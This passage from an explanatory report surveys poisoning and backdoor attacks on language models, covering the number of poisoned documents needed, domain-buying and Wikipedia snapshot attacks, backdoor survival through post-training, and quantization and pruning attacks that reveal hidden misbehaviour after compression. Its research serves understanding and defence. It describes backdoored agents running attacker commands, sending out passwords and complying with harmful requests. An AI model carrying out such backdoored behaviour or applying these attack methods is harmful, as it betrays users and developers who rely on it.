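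The article defines each attack by what the attacker manipulates. Its definition of model poisoning is narrower than NIST's, which covers an attacker who controls the model and its parameters by any route. If an intruder replaced the weights of a finished model on a company's server, NIST's definition would cover the attack, but the article's would not, because the weights would not be a component "used in training". The article's general requirement to resist outside interference could still apply. That requirement could also cover a false document in a retrieval archive, which would fall outside the article's specific definitions unless a court counted it as an input.

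The duty falls on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name. A provider that builds on someone else's model therefore has to consider poisoning that happened before the provider was involved. When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, it set these requirements to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for those systems and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

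## How much poisoned data does an attack need in pretraining and in fine-tuning?

Most taxonomies that subdivide training separate pretraining from fine-tuning, and attackers face different conditions in each. Almost anyone can add to the web text used in pretraining, and software does nearly all the checking. Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, and developers usually assemble them in private. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small research pipeline with 100 billion tokens of web text, about 135,000 demonstrations of good answers and 9,369 preference pairs. A few people could read all the preference pairs in a few weeks.

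Experiments since 2025 suggest that the number of poisoned documents often matters much more than their share of the training data. Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of that data, which made pretraining look very hard to attack, because even 0.1 per cent of a large corpus is a huge amount of text.

### Getting into the data

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an outsider would do it.

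One way to poison a dataset is to buy expired domains that it lists, as in the NIST report's example. In each of the ten datasets the team first studied, most of them collections of captioned images, an attacker could buy control of at least 0.01 per cent of the images for $60 a year or less. The researchers bought six domains per dataset to see whether anyone still downloaded the lists. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they returned only error messages. They then simulated an attack on their own copy of a dataset of 400 million images. Replacing 1,000 images was enough to make the trained model misclassify a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time.

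Wikipedia is harder to poison because volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes. However, developers train on snapshots of the English edition that come out twice a month, and the snapshot software copies articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict, to within about half an hour, when the software would copy an article. An attacker could edit the article just before then, and the snapshot would keep the edit even if a volunteer soon reversed it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this could poison 6.5 per cent of English articles, though bans and limits on editing would reduce the figure.

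The team looked for signs of a domain-buying attack in two datasets and found none. Six datasets now publish a hash of each image, a digital fingerprint that reveals any change. Harmless changes alter the hash too, so this defence can reject usable images. Of 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested holding each snapshot back for a day so that it could include volunteers' corrections.

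Outsiders have fewer ways to reach fine-tuning data. An attacker might work for a contractor that writes examples, or upload examples to a fine-tuning service open to customers. Li and colleagues report that most research on fine-tuning attacks assumes the attacker can insert training examples, but there is much less evidence about how easily a real attacker could do so.

### The 250-document result

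Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models from scratch, each with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a computing budget, so the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. To separate the effects of model size and data, the team also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount.

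The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that defeats safety training can only be tested after that training. They measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text had clearly degraded.

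The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Perplexity rose least in the smallest model, by about 240, compared with 400 or more in the larger ones. The backdoor generally appeared once a model had been trained on a certain number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text it had also been trained on by then.

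Souly and colleagues then tried a different backdoor, which switched the output from English to German, on an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model halfway through pretraining. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model saw.

A plausible explanation is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so more of it gives the model no evidence against the link between the trigger and the gibberish. The result doesn't contradict the percentage limit that Kearns and Li proved in 1993, because that limit concerns a learner's accuracy on ordinary inputs. A model with a backdoor can stay accurate on those, since they almost never contain the trigger.

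### A fixed count in a growing corpus

Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data. The poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens.

| Pretraining corpus | Documents needed to reach 0.1% | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
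| 40 billion (2 billion parameters) | 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 140 billion (7 billion parameters) | 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 260 billion (13 billion parameters) | 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 5.93 trillion (Olmo 3) | 3.5 million | 0.000007% |

As the corpus grows, an attack gets harder if it needs a fixed percentage of poisoned data, but easier if it needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, because a larger corpus includes more pages where an attacker can plant them. The last row is only a calculation, since Souly and colleagues tested nothing near that size.

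Anthropic, which took part in the study, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code or getting round safety guardrails. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment planted on a web page has a 0.13 per cent chance of reaching the final corpus. At that rate, an attacker would need to plant about 190,000 comments for 250 to survive.

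Some evidence suggests that behaviours that are harder to teach need more poisoned data. When Hu and colleagues tried to make an agent run an attacker's command, 250 poisoned documents produced no successes in any run. But they measured this after post-training, so the backdoor may have been too hard to learn from so few documents, or post-training may have removed it.

### Counts in fine-tuning

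Souly and colleagues found much the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that normally refuses harmful requests, to comply when the request ended with a trigger phrase. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They summarised the results with a fitted formula, in which *n* is the size of the dataset and *b* is the number of poisoned examples:

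success rate = 0.86 × *n*<sup>−(0.86<sup>*b*</sup>)</sup>

By this formula, the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80 per cent success rate barely rises with dataset size, from about 30 in a dataset of 1,000 (3 per cent) to about 34 in a dataset of 100,000 (0.034 per cent). The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same results.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on how the developer trains the model. One factor is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. In tests on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number needed for 80 per cent success rose from 20 to 90 when the learning rate was cut to a sixteenth of its highest setting.

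The amount of poisoned data an attack needs also depends on the behaviour it is meant to teach. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by input length, which reached an average success rate of 91 per cent with 90 poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) taught a model with 4 billion parameters to make a hidden tool call. In 161 training runs, the backdoor never became reliable with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those examples made up nearly half the dataset.

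The number of poisoned examples an attack needs also doesn't carry over reliably from one model to another. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports that a backdoor causing misclassification worked almost every time on models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, but at most 15 per cent of the time on Llama-3.1-8B. The same Llama model was the most vulnerable to a backdoor that stopped it refusing requests. The 250-document figure comes from one family of experiments on one simple behaviour, so a defender can't treat it as a general safety threshold.

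### When clean data strengthens the poison

In all these experiments, adding clean data either made little difference or weakened the attack. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which adding clean data strengthens the attack.

Researchers told a "teacher" model to answer only in German and gave it requests from a user called Michael to continue lists of numbers. Its answers contained only numbers. The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the "student", on 5,000 of these exchanges. Earlier research had shown that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from seemingly unrelated data if both start from the same model. But when the researchers asked this student ordinary questions that mentioned Michael, it never answered in German.

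Next they added 100,000 clean number lists, which the original model had written for users with other names or no name. The student now answered in German 72 per cent of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, so the extra training time was not the cause.

The team also varied the poisoned share of a dataset fixed at 30,000 examples. The rate of German answers peaked at 58.7 per cent when 30 per cent of the data was poisoned, and was zero when the data was all clean or all poisoned.

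Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of identifying the cause. Every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name Michael, so training could link German to either one. Linking it to the task takes a smaller change to the model, because the task makes up most of the prompt and the name is only one word. An ordinary question about Michael doesn't include the number task, so it doesn't trigger German. The clean lists contain the task without the name or German, which rules out the task as the cause and leaves the name.

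They express the idea in a simple regression model. With *p* poisoned and *n* clean examples, the fraction of the teacher's trait that the student shows when it sees the trigger is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *qn*))

*q* runs from 0, for unrelated clean data, to 1, for clean data that matches the poison except for the trigger and the trait. The constants *a* and *c* describe how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and *c* is much larger. With the paper's illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, *L* is 3 per cent for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 1,000 matching clean examples raises it to 37 per cent, and adding 100,000 raises it to 76 per cent. Adding unrelated clean data leaves *L* at 3 per cent, whatever the amount.

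The number of poisoned examples still matters. In the same formula, 100 poisoned examples can never raise *L* above about 6 per cent. In the German experiment, the student needed about 500 poisoned examples even with 100,000 clean ones.

The effect also occurs in image classification. Clarke and colleagues trained a small classifier on 500 digits that had a white patch in the corner and the false label "7", along with correctly labelled digits of other kinds. When the researchers added the patch to those other digits, the classifier labelled only 9.8 per cent of them as sevens. This rose to 60.5 per cent after they added 9,000 clean images of the same kind as the poisoned digits to the training data.

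These findings may also help explain why clean data made so little difference in the Llama experiment. For every poisoned example, that dataset already included a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The model therefore had the contrast it needed between requests with and without the trigger, and the thousands of harmless examples that the researchers added were a different kind of data.

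The number of poisoned examples an attack needs therefore depends on the rest of the dataset as well as on the poison. A company could buy fine-tuning examples, test them by training a model on them alone, and find nothing wrong, then create a backdoor when it mixes them with its own clean examples. So far, the evidence comes from fine-tuning two small language models and from the image classifier. Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining.

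### Demonstrations and preference pairs

The poisoned data in the experiments on Llama and GPT-3.5 Turbo were demonstrations, the examples used in supervised fine-tuning. The attacker adds a trigger to the prompt and writes the answer they want the model to give. A human reviewer may well notice a harmful answer because it looks out of place among good ones.

An attacker can poison a preference pair by adding a trigger to the prompt and swapping the labels on the better and worse answers, without writing any new answers. This may be harder to spot, since preference data for safety training normally includes harmful answers as examples of what to avoid.

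Poisoned pairs may also affect the chatbot only indirectly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use the pairs to train a reward model, which then scores the chatbot's own answers. The attacker has to corrupt the reward model first, and the chatbot then has to encounter the trigger, produce a bad answer and get a high score for it. Direct preference optimisation, a newer method, trains the chatbot on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model.

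Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr attacked the version with a reward model in 2023. According to Clarke and colleagues' summary, poisoning less than about 5 per cent of the preference data did not produce a universal backdoor, one that works on harmful requests in general. In a set of 9,369 pairs, 5 per cent is about 470. *PoisonBench*, a 2024 set of tests, found that attacks on preference data were also feasible against direct preference optimisation.

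Preference data therefore looks harder to poison than demonstrations, where a few dozen poisoned examples can be enough. But Souly and colleagues point out that these earlier studies did not examine how success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data. The 5 per cent figure could reflect a fixed number of poisoned examples in a dataset of one particular size. If so, collecting more preference pairs would give a developer little extra protection.

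## Does an attack planted at one training stage survive the later ones?

Later training may overwrite a behaviour that an attacker planted with poisoned data at an earlier stage. In published experiments, the results range from almost complete survival of the behaviour to almost complete removal. The outcome depends on what the behaviour is, how firmly the model learned it and what the later training data contains, so the stage of entry alone is a poor predictor of whether an attack will survive.

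### Early evidence in both directions

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early result, fine-tuned backdoors into language models and found that they survived ordinary safety training on clean data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) points out that this fine-tuning used large amounts of malicious data after pretraining, and that it is unclear whether a real attacker could get that kind of access.

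Zhang and colleagues therefore put the poison in the pretraining data. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. The poisoned documents imitated conversations between a user and an assistant. After pretraining, the team applied supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, both on clean data, and compared the results with unpoisoned models. They tried four attacks:

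- A trigger that made the model produce gibberish. This survived, in some models for every prompt tested, and it still worked when the team cut the poison to 0.001 per cent.
- A trigger that made the model repeat its prompt, which could expose private text. This survived too. In models with more than a billion parameters, it extracted more than a handwritten attack on a clean model did.
- A bias towards one product or one false fact, with no trigger. This survived as a consistent shift in the model's preferences.
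- A trigger that made the model comply with harmful requests. The team found no consistent sign that the poisoned models were less safe than clean ones.

The last result seems to conflict with *Sleeper Agents*, but it may be due more to the models than to safety training. The poisoned models often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models had too little pretraining to learn a behavior as complicated as answering a harmful request coherently.

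### A backdoor that post-training brought out

Hu and colleagues took the same approach to agents in October 2026. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, again with 0.1 per cent of it poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that types commands into a terminal, using clean data for supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

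One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could easily turn up in an honest request from someone working at Anthropic. In the largest model, the attack succeeded on 92.7 per cent of test prompts with the file path and 10.5 per cent with the rare string.

Those figures count a prompt as a success if the agent produced the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues chose this measure because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs the attack to work only once. The average success rate in a single attempt was 50.9 per cent with the file path and 1.8 per cent with the rare string.

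The rare-string attack worked repeatedly on a few prompts and hardly ever on the rest. If every attempt had had the same 1.8 per cent chance of success, about 44 per cent of prompts would have produced at least one success in 32 attempts, but only 10.5 per cent did.

This backdoor survived post-training. At the end of pretraining, the file path produced the command in only 3.8 per cent of single attempts. This rose to 48.7 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and barely changed in the two later steps. Hu and colleagues explain the low initial rate by noting that the base model had not yet learned the chat format used in the test. Clean fine-tuning taught it the format, which made the backdoor visible.

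The wording of the poisoned documents made a large difference. In one version, they were sample conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. In the other, they were technical texts, such as a note about a software update, that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. The factual texts produced the 92.7 per cent figure, while the sample conversations produced 3.2 per cent with the same model and trigger.

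### A backdoor that preference training silenced

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, started one stage later, with fine-tuning. They fine-tuned four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which showed the model refusing a harmful request. Poisoning 90 of these refusals (2 per cent) made the models comply with more than 90 per cent of harmful requests that ended in a trigger phrase.

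Clean preference training then reduced the success rate to nearly zero in all four models, both with direct preference optimisation and with reinforcement learning from a reward model. In the smallest model, poisoning as much as 4 per cent of the refusals left no measurable backdoor after clean preference optimisation.

The result changed when the researchers also poisoned the preference data by swapping labels. In the smallest model, poisoning 0.5 per cent of the refusals and 1 per cent of the preference pairs gave a success rate of 100 per cent, compared with 92.8 per cent for poisoning 1.5 per cent of the preference pairs alone. The researchers treat these as equal poisoning budgets, but the percentages refer to different datasets, so the attacker may not have poisoned the same number of examples in each case.

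With a reward model, poisoning 5 per cent of the preference pairs had almost no effect by itself, and the same was true of poisoning the refusals. The two attacks together largely succeeded, except in the smallest model, which resisted even when 10 per cent of the pairs were poisoned.

Sanderson and colleagues call this the "single-attacker illusion". Someone who tests each attack separately, with every other stage clean, will find each one negligible and conclude that the whole training process is safe. The illusion is strongest when training uses a reward model. In direct preference optimisation, a moderate amount of poison in the preference data was dangerous even without an attack at another stage.

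The strongest results require the same trigger in both datasets, so they involve either one attacker who reached both or two who coordinated, not the independent attackers the name suggests. When the researchers gave the two stages different triggers, each attack strengthened the other much less. They scored one model's answers to harmful requests with a clean reward model, which gives lower scores to more harmful answers. The answers averaged 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the fine-tuning trigger and −5.23 with the preference-training trigger.

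The paper also concludes that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor without eliminating it, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the two-stage attacks, the backdoor never went through a clean stage, because the preference data was also poisoned and could have preserved it. In a three-stage experiment that comes closer to a test, the team poisoned the fine-tuning data, applied clean direct preference optimisation, and then used a poisoned reward model. The backdoor did not come back. Poisoned preference data can therefore preserve an earlier backdoor, but it's less clear that it can reactivate one that clean training has already deactivated.

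### Partial survival

Other attacks weaken. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, from July 2026, tested whether comments on web pages could teach a model to favour one company over another, such as Citroën over Renault. The researchers pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on clean chat and safety examples. They checked whether each model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the attacker's choice than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

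Before fine-tuning, 0.1 per cent poison raised the preference for the attacker's choice by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and the largest model. After fine-tuning, 7.4 points of that increase (about 40 per cent) remained in the smallest model and 2.6 points (about 14 per cent) in the largest. When the poison had no labels marking the question and the answer, none of the increase remained in the largest model.

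In *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026), the attacker poisons reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that some models write before an answer, and leaves the question and the correct answer unchanged. In one experiment, the working in ten chemistry examples, out of a dataset of 1,000, mentioned an invented textbook. A model trained on this dataset recommended the book in 79 per cent of its answers about how to study organic chemistry.

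Three more passes of fine-tuning on clean reasoning data only reduced the success rate of this kind of attack from 81 to 80 per cent in a 14-billion-parameter model. Direct preference optimisation on mathematics problems had a larger effect in a 3-billion-parameter model, reducing the rate from 60 to 56 per cent after one pass and to 51 per cent after two. The model's score on a mathematics test also fell, from 63.8 to 51.2 per cent, so the training was damaging useful skills as well as weakening the attack.

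A developer may also start from a model that somebody else has compromised. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, built such models for programming agents. A particular comment in the code made the agent send a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. The team then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer might, first fine-tuning them on 5,000 clean examples of programming work and then using reinforcement learning.

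Fine-tuning cut the attack's success rate from 100 per cent to 8, 20 and 7 per cent in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 7, 20 and 8 per cent. Each figure comes from 100 tests, so a change of one percentage point reflects a single test. In a variant with the trigger near the start of the task, the rate in the largest model rose from 6 to 12 per cent during reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues do not know why, or whether it would happen again.

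*Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports a much more durable backdoor in a similar situation. The backdoor still worked more than 90 per cent of the time in one set of agent tasks, and every time in another, after the model was fine-tuned on thousands of clean examples. The researchers had used a lot of poisoned data to plant it, half the training data for the first set of tasks and a quarter for the second.

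### The results side by side

| Work | Poisoned stage | Planted behaviour | Later clean training | What remained | Effect of model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining | Gibberish; compliance with harmful requests | Fine-tuning, preference training | Gibberish survived; compliance did not | No clear trend for either |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining | Running the attacker's command | Fine-tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning | 50.9% in one attempt, 92.7% in 32 (file path, 4 billion parameters) | Higher success in larger models |
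| *Computational Propaganda* | Pretraining | Preference for a company | Fine-tuning | 14–40% of the shift at the two ends of the size range | Less retained in larger models |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Compliance with harmful requests | Preference training | Almost nothing | None when later training was clean |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Biased recommendations and similar | Fine-tuning or preference training | 80% after fine-tuning; 51% after preference training | Not compared after later training |
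| Zhan and colleagues | Before release of the model | Sending out passwords | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | 7–20% | No clear trend |
| *Malice in Agentland* | Fine-tuning | Malicious actions by an agent | Fine-tuning | Over 90% | Not compared |

Some backdoors survive clean training almost unchanged, while others disappear. Findings on model size also conflict, with larger models seeming more vulnerable in one pretraining study and less vulnerable in another.

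### Does later training contradict the attack?

Later training may remove a planted behaviour when it includes examples of the opposite behaviour. Chaudhari and colleagues explain their own results in a similar way, suggesting that the preference data contained reasoning that conflicted with what the model had learned. This explanation also fits Sanderson and colleagues' experiment, although they do not test it. Safety data contains many harmful requests that the model should refuse, and a triggered request looks the same except for a few added words. By contrast, developers have little reason to add examples to ordinary post-training that show what an agent should do about an unusual file path.

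But contradiction can't be the whole explanation. Clean chat and safety examples contain little about Citroën and Renault, yet they removed most of the preference in the larger models. In *Malice in Agentland*, the clean data came from the same source as the poisoned data, with the malicious examples taken out. That data should have contradicted the backdoor about as directly as data without the trigger can, but the backdoor survived.

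Zhan and colleagues give a more precise account. Let *L* be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the malicious command. After one small step of clean training, the new loss is approximately

*L*<sub>new</sub> ≈ *L*<sub>old</sub> − *η*(*g*<sub>b</sub> · *g*<sub>c</sub>)

Here *η* is the learning rate, and *g*<sub>b</sub> and *g*<sub>c</sub> are the gradients of the backdoor's loss and the clean loss. Each gradient points in the direction in which its loss rises fastest as the weights change. Clean training strengthens the backdoor if the two gradients point in similar directions, because their product is then positive. It weakens the backdoor if they point in opposing directions, and has almost no effect on it if they are at right angles.

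A backdoor should therefore be more likely to survive if it has a low loss at the start of the developer's training and a gradient compatible with that training. Zhan and colleagues compared models that differed mainly in one property or the other, and each property was associated with a higher success rate after fine-tuning. They then adjusted a backdoored 7-billion-parameter model to improve both properties before handing it over. Its success rate after clean fine-tuning was 74 per cent, compared with 20 per cent without the adjustment, and it was 76 per cent after reinforcement learning. They made the adjustment without seeing the developer's data, using similar examples of their own.

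The difference in initial strength may also explain why the backdoor in *Malice in Agentland* lasted so well, given how much poison was used to plant it. This is an inference, because nobody has measured the two sets of models in the same way.

Later training can reverse an earlier influence. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues added documents about AI systems behaving badly to the pretraining data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The experiment tested general tendencies and involved no trigger. Before post-training, the model chose the bad action in 51 per cent of test scenarios, compared with 45 per cent for a model without the extra documents. After both models received the same post-training, the one trained on the extra documents chose the bad action less often. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training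 to target. But when they added such documents only near the end of base training, the harmful effect lasted.

### Belief or imitation?

Hu and colleagues have a different explanation for why factual texts worked so much better than sample conversations. They suggest that sample conversations teach the model a way of responding, which later conversations can easily overwrite, while factual texts teach it something more like a belief about what a situation calls for. In their view, post-training teaches the model to use tools but never corrects that belief, so the agent acts on it.

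This explanation is plausible, but they did not measure beliefs directly, and their two sets of documents differed in other ways. For example, the factual texts came in 50 styles and the conversations in 20. Other evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues used sample conversations throughout, and three of their four attacks survived. In the experiment with company preferences, the largest model retained none of the unlabelled poison, which looked most like ordinary prose. The form of the poison clearly matters, but the explanation based on belief is still a hypothesis.

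### Why the trends with model size disagree

The two pretraining studies with opposing results measured different things. *Computational Propaganda* compares each model before and after fine-tuning, so it measures how much of an effect survives. Hu and colleagues mainly compare finished agents. With the file path, and counting a success if any of 32 attempts worked, their success rates were 13.1 per cent for the smallest model, 51.9 per cent for the middle one and 92.7 per cent for the largest.

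That gap already existed after supervised fine-tuning, when the rates were 14.2, 55.9 and 92.0 per cent. The later steps removed little of the backdoor at any model size. The larger models may have learned the backdoor better, or kept more of it through fine-tuning. The results don't show which, because the base models could not yet handle the chat format. Hu and colleagues favour the second explanation, that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training.

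The two teams also used different measures. One measured small shifts in probability and the other counted complete malicious commands, which are much harder to produce by chance. Their ranges of model size overlap only between 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues trained each model three times from different random starting points, and the middle-sized model's final success rate varied from 24.4 to 83.5 per cent. Neither trend is a safe basis for predicting results in a commercial model hundreds of times larger.

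### Testing one stage at a time

Testing at only one stage can lead someone to underestimate or overestimate an attack. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, the file path worked in about one attempt in 26 straight after pretraining, and clean fine-tuning then raised that to nearly one in two. Sanderson and colleagues' models had a serious backdoor straight after fine-tuning, but the next clean stage removed it. Someone who tested poisoned preference data on a clean model, with a reward model in between, could have approved a dataset that was dangerous in combination with an earlier attack.

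Developers therefore need to test the final model and retest it after any later change, since even compressing a model can activate dormant behaviour. To learn how much poison a training process can tolerate, researchers need to poison several stages at once. They can't tell how much of a backdoor will remain after training from the number of poisoned documents that installs it in one stage.

Testing the finished model is still difficult without knowing the trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so those tasks didn't reveal the backdoor. To learn more about survival without waiting for an attack, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a developer could plant harmless backdoors in a large pretraining run, in different amounts, and check which still work at the end. Because the developer would know the triggers, it could test each backdoor after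 every stage.

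## Can a model be attacked between training and use?

After a developer finishes training a model, people often compress it to fit on smaller computers, merge it with other models, attach adapters, or package its weights with settings files. Much of this work needs no training data and happens before anyone sends the model a prompt, so it doesn't clearly belong to either training or use. Researchers have found ways to attack each of these steps. In many of the attacks, the published model behaves well until someone unknowingly makes it malicious by carrying out one of the steps.

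Nearly all of this research concerns models whose weights anyone can download. An outsider can't swap the weights that a company keeps on its own servers, though an insider might.

### How rounding can hide an attack

Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 7-billion-parameter model that takes up about 26 gigabytes at 32 bits per weight and 3.3 gigabytes at 4 bits.

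This compression saves space by rounding each weight to the nearest allowed value. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Two models that differ in every weight can therefore have the same compressed form.

Suppose a toy model misbehaves whenever two of its weights add up to more than 0.55. An attacker first trains it to misbehave, with both weights at 0.34, then lowers them both to 0.26. This brings the total down to 0.52, so the model behaves normally when tested. When a user compresses it, both weights become 0.3, the total rises to 0.6, and the misbehaviour comes back.

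*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) described attacks of this kind on image classifiers. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, extended them to language models in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a model until it misbehaves both at full precision (before compression) and after quantization.
2. For each weight, calculate the range of values that would round to the same compressed value.
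3. Train the misbehaviour out of the full-precision model. Whenever a weight leaves its range, move it back to the edge.

The simplest quantization methods split the weights into blocks and divide each weight by *s*, the largest absolute value in its block. They then round the result to the nearest value in a fixed list, *α*<sub>1</sub>, *α*<sub>2</sub> and so on. Except at the two ends of the list, a weight *w* that rounds to *α*<sub>*j*</sub> can lie anywhere in the range

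*s*(*α*<sub>*j*−1</sub> + *α*<sub>*j*</sub>)/2 < *w* < *s*(*α*<sub>*j*</sub> + *α*<sub>*j*+1</sub>)/2

With *s* = 1 and list values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, this gives a range of 0.25 to 0.35. The attacker leaves the largest weight in each block unchanged to keep *s* the same. The repaired model is then certain to compress to the malicious one from step 1. To attack several compression formats at once, the attacker keeps each weight where the formats' ranges overlap.

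The team found a well-behaved model within those ranges in every scenario they tried, though one isn't guaranteed to exist. One attacked programming model, StarCoder-3b, wrote secure code in 82.6 per cent of tests at full precision, compared with 70.5 per cent for the original. After 8-bit quantization, the attacked model did so in only 2.8 per cent. The improvement at full precision helps the attacker by giving people a reason to download the model.

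In another test, a compressed model mentioned McDonald's in up to 74.7 per cent of its answers, while the full-precision version almost never did. A weaker attack made compressed models refuse up to 39.1 per cent of harmless requests. None of these attacks needs a trigger phrase, because compression acts as the trigger, and they can affect anyone who uses the compressed model.

Song and colleagues strengthened the attack by training the model to widen the gap between the probabilities of harmful and harmless answers. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with ranges across three compression formats.

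| Behaviour | Song and colleagues, full precision | 2024 method, compressed | Song and colleagues, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting an advertisement | 0% | 23–25% | 69–76% |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0% | 18–25% | 63–73% |
| Complying with harmful requests | 2.5% | 82–89% | 94–96% |

More elaborate compression can stop an attacker from calculating exact ranges, but it does not prevent the attack. GGUF, a file format popular with people who run models on their own computers, has "k-quant" methods that choose the rounding scale by optimising over a group of weights together. Changing one weight can therefore alter how its neighbours round.

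*Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) used approximate ranges instead. The attack froze the weights that matter most for the scale and mostly let each of the others move only between its original value and its rounded one. One attacked version of Llama 3.1-8B worked against nine GGUF formats. It wrote secure code in every test at full precision, but in only 11 to 44 per cent of tests after compression. In the advertising test, the compressed versions mentioned McDonald's in 24 to 86 per cent of answers.

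The method carried over only partly to GPTQ, a compression technique that uses sample text to adjust its rounding. On a smaller model, the insecure-code attack still worked, but the advertising attack almost completely failed.

### Pruning away the repair

Pruning compresses a model by setting its least important weights to zero. An attacker can exploit this by putting the bad behaviour in important weights and a correction in unimportant ones. In a toy model, the important weights might add 5 to the score for a harmful answer and the unimportant ones subtract 5, so pruning the unimportant ones would raise the score by 5.

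Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, did this with five models. They scored each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of the input it receives, as the common pruning method Wanda does. They trained the misbehaviour into the top-scoring half of the weights, then trained it out by changing only the bottom 1 or 5 per cent. In many cases, users' pruning would remove more than 99 per cent of those low-scoring weights, even though the attacker had to guess which weights would be removed.

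The attacked version of Qwen2.5-7B complied with 9.3 per cent of harmful requests before pruning, and with 93 per cent after the pruning method Wanda removed half its weights. Pruning also raised the rate for the original, unattacked model, from 7.7 to 22 per cent.

The attack was less reliable against SparseGPT, a pruning method that adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the ones it removes. With half its weights removed, the attacked Llama 3.1-8B complied with 36 per cent of harmful requests under SparseGPT, compared with 92.3 per cent under Wanda.

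### Merging models

Merging combines the skills of several fine-tuned models without further training. If *W*<sub>0</sub> is a base model's weights and *W*<sub>1</sub> and *W*<sub>2</sub> are the weights of two models fine-tuned from it, a simple merge is

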